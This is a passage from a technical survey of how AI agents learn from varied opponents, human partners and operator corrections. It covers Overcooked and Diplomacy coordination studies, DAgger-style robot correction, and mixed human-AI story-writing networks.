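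Which opponents a program faces can matter more than how different they look. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) studied Pong and two chasing games, in which each side evolved in turn against 50 opponents from the other side. They chose opponents by how varied their behaviour looked, at random, or by the results of a tournament. One tournament method picked opponents that produced different rankings of the other side's players. For instance, a mouse that escapes fast cats but not careful ones poses a different challenge from a mouse that does the opposite.

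Choosing opponents this way produced stronger players. In the cat-and-mouse game, the best cat caught 57% of all the mice in the final comparison, compared with 42% when the researchers chose opponents for varied behaviour and 40% when they chose at random. All three methods used the same total number of test games. Choosing for varied behaviour was therefore little better than choosing at random, even though varied behaviour is the most obvious measure of diversity.

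Every player in all three games had a weakness, but a set of players could cover for the weaknesses of its members. When opponents were chosen by ranking, the typical set of cats included at least one that could catch any given mouse in the comparison, whereas some mice escaped every cat when opponents were chosen for varied behaviour. A program could benefit from such a set in a real contest only if it recognised its opponent early enough to switch to the right strategy.

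Finding enough useful opponents also takes a lot of computing power. In KataGo's arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It searches directly for a wide range of situations in which a trained program fails, without training an adversary. Such a search could supply many more kinds of ring than a person could write down, though KataGo would still have to learn what they have in common.

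## Game-playing agents that must work with people

Two people who can't contact each other have to meet in a town with four equally good squares. Each goes to one square, and they score a point if they choose the same one.

Suppose an agent learns this game by self-play. Its two copies go to random squares until they happen to meet, perhaps in the west square. Training rewards them for this, so they go west more often, meet there more often, and soon go nowhere else. They now have a perfect score, and more training won't change it. But a separately trained agent may settle on a different square, and on average two separately trained agents will meet only a quarter of the time. A person who always waits in the north square will never meet the agent that goes west.

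The agent has collapsed into a private convention that works only when both players follow it. Unlike KataGo, which lost to opponents who exploited its weakness, this agent fails even with a partner who is trying to help. Researchers call the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner zero-shot coordination.

Information about people can help. If 70% of people go north and 10% go to each of the other three squares, an agent that knows this can go north and score 0.7 on average. Practising with a varied set of partners doesn't reveal which square people prefer, so an agent trained that way would average only 0.25. But if the agent can see its partner walking and change direction, it can learn from the same practice to follow. It will then meet nearly everyone, so knowing people's favourite square adds very little.

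### Overcooked with and without human data

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. One of the five kitchen layouts is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

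The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this human model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a group of three that learned together. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens, and about as well as the better alternative in the other two.

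The self-play agents failed in much the same way as the agent in the town. In the ring, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partners filled the other.

The advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. The researchers also removed 41 games from the analysis, many of them because the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. Those games are relevant because many people will try to break a new system. With them included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

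Training with human-like partners could also make an agent worse. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well, because they let the model earn all the points. The researchers had to begin with self-play and introduce the human model gradually.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without training on any human games. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved a copy of each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a final agent with all 96 saved copies as its partners. Because these partners no longer learned, the final agent had to adapt to them.

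In a trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different types of agent. Teams that included the agent trained with varied partners delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred it to the human-model agent, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence that human data have nothing to add. The human model came from only five recorded games per kitchen, and the researchers set half of that data aside for testing. They were therefore comparing 96 varied partners with a single model of people built from little data. They suggest that combining the two approaches might work even better.

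They also tested which kind of variety mattered, using a separate human model as the partner:

| Partners during training | Average soups delivered |
|---|---|
| 4 agents, each at three stages | 8.4 |
| 32 agents, each at three stages | 10.6 |
| 128 agents, each at three stages | 10.8 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only | 4.7 |
| 32 agents with varied network designs, fully trained only | 7.0 |

Four agents, each saved at three stages of training, were more useful practice partners than 32 experts. This suggests that clashing conventions were not the main problem. If they had been, the 32 experts should have helped more, since each had settled on its own way of playing. The final agent seems to have benefited most from practising with partners that played badly or stood still, as the people in the trial often did.

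However, real players do use different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found several among 25 people who played in the ring kitchen. Of four agents, only the one trained with partners chosen to be incompatible with one another scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

An agent trained with varied partners can still miss what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method still added onions to the player's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had learned only to raise the score, so they presumably gave it little practice with personal tastes.

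### Unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their human model helped just because its erratic behaviour put the agent in a wider range of situations, and not because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that many of the failures in Overcooked come from training agents on too narrow a range of situations.

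They illustrate the idea with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. In self-play, Alice settles on particular buttons, so Bob learns about only a few bulbs and may guess wrongly with a new Alice who presses others. Bob needs to see more bulbs, but the players don't need to agree on a convention. When he trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

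To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play in each kitchen. They then trained ten more with varied starting positions. At intervals they paired these agents with one another, saved every tenth position from the resulting games, and used the saved positions to start new rounds of self-play. The agents therefore practised in situations that unfamiliar partners create, although they trained only with copies of themselves. The table shows average scores when agents played with their own copies and with the other agents in their group.

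| Kitchen | Usual starts, own copy | Usual starts, stranger | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

These agents never had trouble playing with strangers in two of the kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger. In the ring, they reduced the gap from 118 points to 71. It makes sense that a gap remained, because walking clockwise is incompatible with walking anticlockwise, and seeing more positions doesn't settle which way to go.

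Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which practice with more situations would not be enough. In some, only one cook can see the recipe and must communicate it to the other. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen, where wrong soups lose points, they scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with unfamiliar agents. Training with varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar agents only to −17. Strouse and colleagues' method, which trains agents with varied partners, raised it to 46, but those agents scored only 64 with their own copies. So varied partners prevented the worst misunderstandings but didn't give the agents a good way to communicate. These tests paired agents only with other agents, so they don't show how well people would have interpreted the signals.

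### Invented partners and unfamiliar kitchens

Training many agents from different random starts is an inefficient way to collect conventions, because several may settle on the same one. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. The researchers used self-play to train five sets of four agents. Each set covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one set all four agents favoured the western landmark. The researchers call this mode collapse, but chance alone could explain it, since four agents choosing at random would cover about 2.7 landmarks on average.

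Their alternative, published in October 2026, uses a language model to generate the partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as that of a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot, and writes a short program for each one. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description. If it doesn't, the language model revises the program using feedback. The final agent then trains with the finished programs.

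The researchers tested this agent in four games with scripted partners that it had not encountered in training. It had the highest average score in every game, and 14 of the 16 partners did better with it than with any of four alternatives. In the landmark game it averaged 1.70 out of 2, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative, although results varied a lot between runs. In Overcooked, the number of styles used in training also mattered. Agents that had trained with only one or two styles always failed completely with at least one new partner. Agents that had trained with three or more scored much better with the most difficult partner.

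The Overcooked comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The alternatives included agents trained with self-play partners, and none of the 20 self-play partners examined had really learned to deliver soup; deliveries rounded to 0% of their recorded actions. The test partners, such as a cook who only fills pots, also have the sort of distinct roles that a language model would easily think of. No people took part, and Teiletche and colleagues accept that a human trial is still necessary. Their method still depends partly on human data, because the language model learned from human writing what a plausible player might do.

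Training an agent in varied kitchens is another way to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained this way might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that self-play across many generated kitchens helps agents work with people. Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partners, but this did not work well with standard models.

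Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in November 2026. They trained partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved copies at different stages of training. They then trained a final agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The final agent also had to predict the state of the kitchen one step later. This encouraged it to anticipate its partner, because the next state depends on both cooks' moves. Without the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

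In their trial, 73 people were split between two kitchens, and each played one game with each of six types of agent. The new agent scored significantly higher on average than each of the five alternatives. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the alternatives had trained specifically in the kitchen where they were tested.

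More varied partners don't fully explain this result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each training group acted in the same position. Averaged across the five standard kitchens, the new agent's partners were the least varied of the four groups, at 0.30 compared with 0.43 for the highest. Varying the kitchens seems to have made up for this. But varying the environment alone wasn't enough in a simpler game where two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions could handle new positions, but when their partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as the agent trained with varied positions and partners.

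The human trial shows that agents can cooperate well with people in these kitchens without human data. It did not include an agent trained on human games, so it does not show whether human data would improve the agents further.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Human data made a much bigger difference in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they reveal their orders at the same time. Players need temporary allies to make progress. One player's unit can support an ally's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders from a vast number of possibilities.

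Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version with the same map and rules, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 87% of the available points, or 78% after a correction for luck. Two opponents have nothing to gain from cooperating, so DORA did not need to share any conventions with the people it played. (Like KataGo, it was still exploitable: an agent trained to beat it won about 86 to 90% of their games.)

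The results were very different in the seven-player game. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent trained on human games, while SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each agent did much better among players that shared its conventions.

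DORA's conventions also differed from one training run to another. When the researchers trained it twice from different random starts, the first version scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. Another agent, which started from human play and then improved by self-play, scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but 3.2% among six DORAs. Starting from human play led it to conventions that worked well with human-like players, but did not make it better at working with strangers in general.

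### A penalty for straying from human play

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, the agent that started from human play did best when the researchers stopped training early and kept using its original human-like suggestions for moves. Otherwise, self-play gradually moved it away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with a permanent penalty. Each player in their self-play games maximises

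expected payoff − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy and τ is a human policy, learned by imitating recorded games. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum covers every available action a, which in Diplomacy is a full set of orders. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Let Q(a) be the average payoff from action a. Making that action slightly more likely changes the objective at the rate Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, which gives

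π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The actual algorithm also includes a smoothing term that shrinks as planning continues. The solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with human play in place of the base model.

In the town where 70% of people go north, an agent with a human partner earns 0.7 on average by going north and 0.1 by going to any other square. Under the formula, the agent goes north 81% of the time when λ = 1 and 99.9% when λ = 0.1. With a very large λ, it would copy people exactly and go north 70% of the time. If two actions have equal payoffs, the exponential factors cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, however small λ is. Even a weak penalty can therefore lead the agent to the human convention when several are equally good, while still letting it abandon human habits that greatly reduce its payoff.

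Bakhtin and colleagues designed their agent, Diplodocus, to allow for differences in skill between players. When planning its moves, it drew each player's λ at random from a range of values, so that some modelled players closely imitated people and others mostly pursued the best payoff. It then chose its own orders with a small λ. Diplodocus therefore has varied partners as well as human data, but the partners' play varies around how people play.

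The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games. The ranks cover the 43 participants, human or machine, that played at least five games, and are based on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions.

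| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer. DORA scored close to the 14.3% average, so it wasn't hopeless with people, but its superhuman results in the two-player game did not carry over to the tournament.

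Human play had to keep influencing the training, but people didn't have to be present. The imitation policy was learned from recorded games and stayed fixed during training. Such records can be large. For *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an earlier agent on more than 150,000 human games.

### When variety can replace human data

The two games differ in how much an agent can learn about its partner before a mistake does serious harm. In the standard Overcooked kitchens, both cooks can see everything. If a person starts walking clockwise, the agent can follow, and a wrong first guess wastes a few steps. These kitchens also have few sensible conventions, so a moderately varied group of partners can cover most of them. The agent mainly needs practice at noticing what its partner is doing and coping with unusual situations.

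In Diplomacy, an agent has to commit to its orders before it sees its ally's. It can learn from earlier turns, but a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a single turn, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. Self-taught partners could follow a huge number of conventions without using the ones people use, and human games help by narrowing down the possibilities.

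Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not invent English, however long they trained. The private signals in Gessler and colleagues' kitchens are a smaller version of this problem. A new partner that gets feedback after each delivery might work out a signal during the game, but none of the methods Gessler and colleagues tested did this well.

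Personal tastes fall between these cases. The cook who wants tomato soup reveals this by picking up tomatoes, so an agent could learn to respond by practising with partners who have different tastes. A programmer or a language model could create such partners without recording anyone's games. Human data would matter more if nobody had thought to include a particular taste, or if the player's actions didn't reveal it in time.

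## Robots corrected by human operators

An agent in a shared kitchen loses a few seconds when it misjudges its partner, but a robot arm that closes its fingers too early may push the cup away and then have to carry on from a position it was not prepared for. The collapse here is a loss of control, and it arises from a feedback loop in which the robot's movements determine what its cameras see next. One remedy is to have a human operator act as a corrector, who watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and shows it what to do instead.

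### How small errors grow

Robots often learn by behaviour cloning, in which a person performs the task many times by remote control and a network learns to predict the person's actions from the camera images. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a program learned to steer by copying a human driver, but it kept falling off the track, which floats in space. Extra demonstration laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle. The program often ended up right against one and got stuck, because it had never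 seen a jump from there.

A rough calculation in Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a task has T steps, the robot picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task. If every lost step costs one point, a mistake at the first step costs T points, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is

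εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + ε(1 − ε)²(T − 2) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T − 1)

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 37 points. A robot that recovered from each mistake immediately would lose only 1 point.

In general, a system that copies an expert is guaranteed to lose at most εT² more points than the expert does. In this example that limit is 100 points, the most it is possible to lose, so the guarantee is useless. Doubling the task length, T, quadruples the limit.

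### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, old and new.
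5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the program almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Since the same amount of ordinary demonstration hadn't helped, the improvement came from where the examples were collected, not how many there were.

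The guarantee for DAgger depends on how costly a mistake is to recover from. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner makes εT mistakes on average, and each adds at most u, so the extra cost is at most

uεT

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, this is about 1 point, compared with 100 for copying. If one mistake can cost five points before the expert is back on course, it is about 5. If a mistake sends the robot over a cliff, u is close to T and the advantage over copying disappears.

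The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is defined differently in the two guarantees. For copying, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations that came up while the learner was practising. The learner's situations are more varied, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve in them.

### What the guarantees leave open

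Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can avoid quadratic growth in every task, even if it can question the expert during practice. In their worst case, the learner reaches a situation that never came up in practice and can't get back. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads, so DAgger is no better than copying for such tasks.

Knowing the task's dynamics, meaning where each action leads, does help. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this knowledge lets a learner cut the growth from T² to at most T^1.5. For a 100-step task, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants. The knowledge can come from a good simulator, but not from an expert who only names the right action.

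In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge the case for corrections by showing that copying can be much better than the old guarantee suggests. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, a penalty of −log p when the learner gave the expert's action a probability of p. They analyse whole performances of the task instead of single steps.

Let δ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the task. It loses points relative to the expert only if it departs, and then at most T, so on average it loses at most δT. The older argument bounded δ only by εT, which gives εT² again. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given δ need not grow with the length of the task. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, copying loses at most 1 point on average, the same as in the DAgger example, but without any corrections.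 They also prove that without further assumptions, questioning the expert during practice can't improve on this.

These results assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner applies one rule throughout the task and can represent the expert's rule exactly. Human operators are not that consistent, and when the expert's behaviour varies, quadratic growth can return even with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, but say current theory is too coarse to explain why. Experiments with real robots are therefore better evidence on this question than the guarantees.

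### Corrections or more demonstrations

Most recent experiments start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train it on demonstrations of a particular task, then usually collect corrections with human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). In this variant of DAgger, the operator decides when to take over, and the robot learns from what the operator does next.

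Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, compared corrections with extra demonstrations on a robot with two arms and two 20-joint hands. They began with 200 demonstrations of each task and added either 50 or 100 further episodes. In all four tasks that allowed an operator to take over, corrections led to a higher success rate than the same number of extra demonstrations. With corrections, the robot reached 100% in three of the tasks. In the fourth, passing a marker from one hand to the other, its success rate rose from 10% before any corrections to 65% after 50 and 70% after 100, with 20 trials at each point.

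However, a correction takes more of an operator's time than a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 corrections took 3.9 hours and 100 demonstrations took 2.0, so comparing equal numbers of each favours corrections. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead matched the length of the recordings, adding one hour of either corrected attempts or new demonstrations to a 20-hour dataset. Corrections led to scores 19% higher on average across three long two-handed tasks, although each score comes from only ten attempts. The hour of corrected attempts included stretches when the robot worked by itself, so the operator was in control for less than an hour.

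For the marker task, Zhu and colleagues then stopped the corrections and used reinforcement learning. The robot tried small adjustments to its movements, while the operator reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. This role is closer to supervising than correcting. After 150 attempts, the robot succeeded in 20 trials out of 20, though a robot with a true success rate of 86% would do the same about one time in twenty. With the same total hours of human work, demonstrations and corrections alone reached a success rate of about 75%.

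In another task, turning a marker within one hand, corrections were impossible because the operator couldn't restore the marker's position when taking over. Reinforcement learning still raised the success rate from 50% to 100%. But it did little for robots that succeeded less than about 20% of the time, because they rarely reached situations they could learn from. The corrections therefore mattered most in raising the marker-passing robot's success rate from 10% to a level where trial and error could work.

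### Corrections that make a robot worse

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *BEE* that their method had an average success rate of 91.2% on four tasks, compared with 57.5% for RLT and 42.1% for DSRL. The comparison with RLT does not test whether human correction helps, because RLT also used corrections and only DSRL had none. Zhao and colleagues gave all the methods the same total number of practice episodes and tested each in three rounds of 20 trials per task, without an operator's help.

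| Task | Before practice | DSRL, no corrections | RLT, with corrections | BEE, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Corrections seem to have helped a lot with the cloth and the bowl, where both methods that used them did far better than DSRL. DSRL also learns in a different way, so the gap isn't due to the corrections alone. With the charger, RLT initially made a good robot much worse. The robot's success rate eventually recovered to 97%, but this took about three times as much practice data. Plain DAgger caused a similar drop on the charger, from 90% to 63%.

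Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that corrections are reliable in some respects but not others. When operators corrected the arm that held the charger, their adjustments to its seventh joint varied about three times as much as those to its second. A robot that copies every correction in full learns this variation along with the useful part of each correction.

BEE instead trains a separate model to predict, for each part of a movement, the average correction and how much corrections vary around it. The robot then learns by reinforcement, with a limit on how far it may stray from the predicted correction. The measure of straying is

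ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where aᵢ is the robot's choice for part i of the movement, âᵢ is the predicted corrected action, σᵢ is the predicted spread of corrections, and D is the number of parts. If one joint's spread is three times another's, the same deviation counts for only a ninth as much there. The robot stays close to the operator where operators are consistent and looks for its own solution where they aren't.

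One version of BEE used a single limit that treated all joints alike. It did as well as the full method on the charger but far worse on the snack packet. This is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison with RLT, because RLT had no public code and Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version.

*ROVE* (2026), published in June by a team from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division and three universities, found the same problem in a humanoid robot. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the whole robot by moving their own body. After taking over, even skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the hand back, or spent time getting used to the robot's posture. HG-DAgger treated all of this as expert behaviour. The resulting robot also hesitated, and it did worse on both test tasks than a robot trained only on demonstrations.

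ROVE's remedy is to learn which parts of the recordings are worth copying. It trains a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt will turn out from a given situation. Each step costs one point and a failure costs 500. Suppose half the attempts from some situation finish in 100 more steps and the other half fail immediately. The average outcome is −300. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that beat the estimate than to those that fall short. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the estimate v satisfies

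0.9 (−100 − v) = 0.1 (v + 500)

which gives v = −140. This is much closer to what a good recovery would achieve, so hesitant movements no longer look acceptable by comparison. The critic then labels the best 30% of action sequences as good and the rest as bad. The robot trains on both, with their labels, and its controller steers it towards the good ones when it performs the task.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). The critic also learned from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, so correcting the robot was not the only way people helped.

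The variation in human corrections was the harmful part, and both methods improved the robot by reducing the influence of that variation. These results count against the idea that people help by being unpredictable.

### What happens at the takeover

Much of the inconsistency arises in the first seconds of a correction. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, switching control to the operator makes the robot's hand open. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump. When they switched control directly, the robot often dropped its tool or released the drill's trigger. Their solution copies only how far the operator's fingers have moved since the takeover, so a still hand leaves the robot's grip unchanged. This made the jump 99.8% smaller on one tool.

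An abrupt takeover can also spoil the recording. Zhu and colleagues point out that the operator's first movements may only align their hand with the robot's, and a robot trained on them will learn a movement unrelated to the task. Their system can return the robot to a position from the previous five seconds, before the mistake got worse. It then displays the operator's pose beside the robot's so the operator can match it, and transfers control to the operator over two seconds.

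Abrupt takeovers clearly disrupt the task in progress, but the evidence that they harm learning is more indirect, because neither team trained one robot on smooth takeovers and another on abrupt ones. In *ROVE*, a version that treated the hesitant phase as part of the recovery succeeded in 50% of trials instead of 65%, a difference of only three attempts out of 20. Li and colleagues found that robots generally learned more when the operator nudged their movements than when the operator took over completely, perhaps because the recordings stayed closer to what the robot would do on its own. With ten attempts per robot, this result is also only suggestive.

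### Corrections that carry over to new scenes

In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) gave a robot five to eight corrections per task in simulated kitchens. Retraining the robot on these corrections with HG-DAgger helped in the exact scenes where the operator had stepped in, but not when the objects or the kitchen changed.

Their alternative asks the operator for a movement and the reason for it, such as keeping the mug upright while placing it. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, turns the reason into a short program that determines when the rule applies and measures how badly the robot is breaking it. The system then checks that the program gives the recording a worse score just before the operator took over than during the correction. If it doesn't, the model revises the program. When the rule applies in a new scene, the robot proposes several movements,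 predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the best score.

On a task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many. (The two methods had equal numbers of corrections according to the paper's text, but HG-DAgger had three times as many according to a caption.) From one correction, the method learned a rule to avoid hitting the machine's steam handle, and this rule prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. In simulation, the method had an unusual advantage because it used the simulator's own physics to predict results. On a real robot, with a simpler prediction method, it completed 61% of the stages of its tasks, compared with 35% for the next-best method.

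This suggests that a correction can contain much more information than its movements alone. The operator can explain in a few words which feature of the scene made the robot's action wrong, whereas a robot that only copies the movements needs many examples to work that out.

### Recoveries without an operator

DAgger doesn't require the expert to be a person. In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and calculate the result of each button press. It corrected the learner in the situations the learner reached, as the human driver did in the kart game, and the learner stopped getting stuck.

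*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to robot arms in simulation. A planner works out a correct series of positions for a task, then the system alters one of them by shifting the arm, rotating it or making it stall. If the task fails, the system generates possible movements from the faulty path back to the correct one. It replays the task with each movement and keeps only those that lead to success. For three tasks with cubes, this produced 131,000 pairs of failures and recoveries, far more than an operator could demonstrate. A model trained on these pairs monitored three existing robot models and improved their performance by up to 22.6% on average.

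Every recovery in this dataset works, at least in the simulator, whereas the humanoid operators' first movements did not always work. But the designers specified the failures, which may differ from the mistakes a particular robot tends to make. Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks and did not compare it with human corrections, so it isn't clear how many machine-made recoveries it takes to match one from a person.

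A useful correction must be accurate and address a situation in which the robot actually fails. A planner can meet both requirements when it has a faithful simulator and can start from the robot's own mistakes. Simulators are much less reliable for a soft snack packet or a marker held between several fingers, because small errors in modelling contact change the outcome. The main practical reason to use an operator is that they can correct the real robot without modelling contact.

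## Groups of people and AI agents working together

A robot's operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong, but people can also take turns with AI agents as equals, so that each one's output becomes the next one's input. The work of such a group can become more and more alike, or the group can get stuck on a mediocre answer. Since 2025, several experiments have compared loops with and without people by giving the same task to groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups.

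### Stories rewritten on a grid

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged writers in networks, each a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, a new writer at every position chose one of the neighbours' stories and elaborated on it. All the networks began with the same story, in which John loses his key, panics, then hears his cat playing with it behind the front door.

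One network consisted of people, one of GPT-4o agents, and one of both. In total, 879 people wrote one story each and GPT-4o wrote 996. The paper's figures imply that people wrote 254 of the mixed network's 625 stories, or 41%, although the paper describes that network as half human. Another 100 people then rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity, start to end | Average diversity |
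|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 |
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.823 |

The AI-only network began with the most varied stories, but its diversity fell by 0.034 over the experiment. The mixed network began at about the same level as the human one, gained 0.098 and finished with the highest diversity. GPT-4o tended to drop John and his cat, and its stories drifted towards outer space, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams" recurring across rounds. People kept John, the cat and the keys until the end. Shiiku and colleagues conclude that the mixed network did well because GPT-4o added new material while people preserved what was already there.

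If so, people helped by providing continuity, almost the opposite of the surprise they are supposed to bring. The human-only network produced the least varied stories of the three, and its stories didn't get any better. The AI-only network's collapse was also mild, at less than 4% of its starting diversity, and readers liked its stories far more than the mixed network's throughout.

The diversity scores are calculated with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two stories and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. It does not measure meaning. "The cat hid his key" and "A kitten concealed the keyring" count as very different because they share hardly any words. Two unrelated adventures count as similar if both mention John and his key. People who keep the character's name therefore get lower diversity scores.

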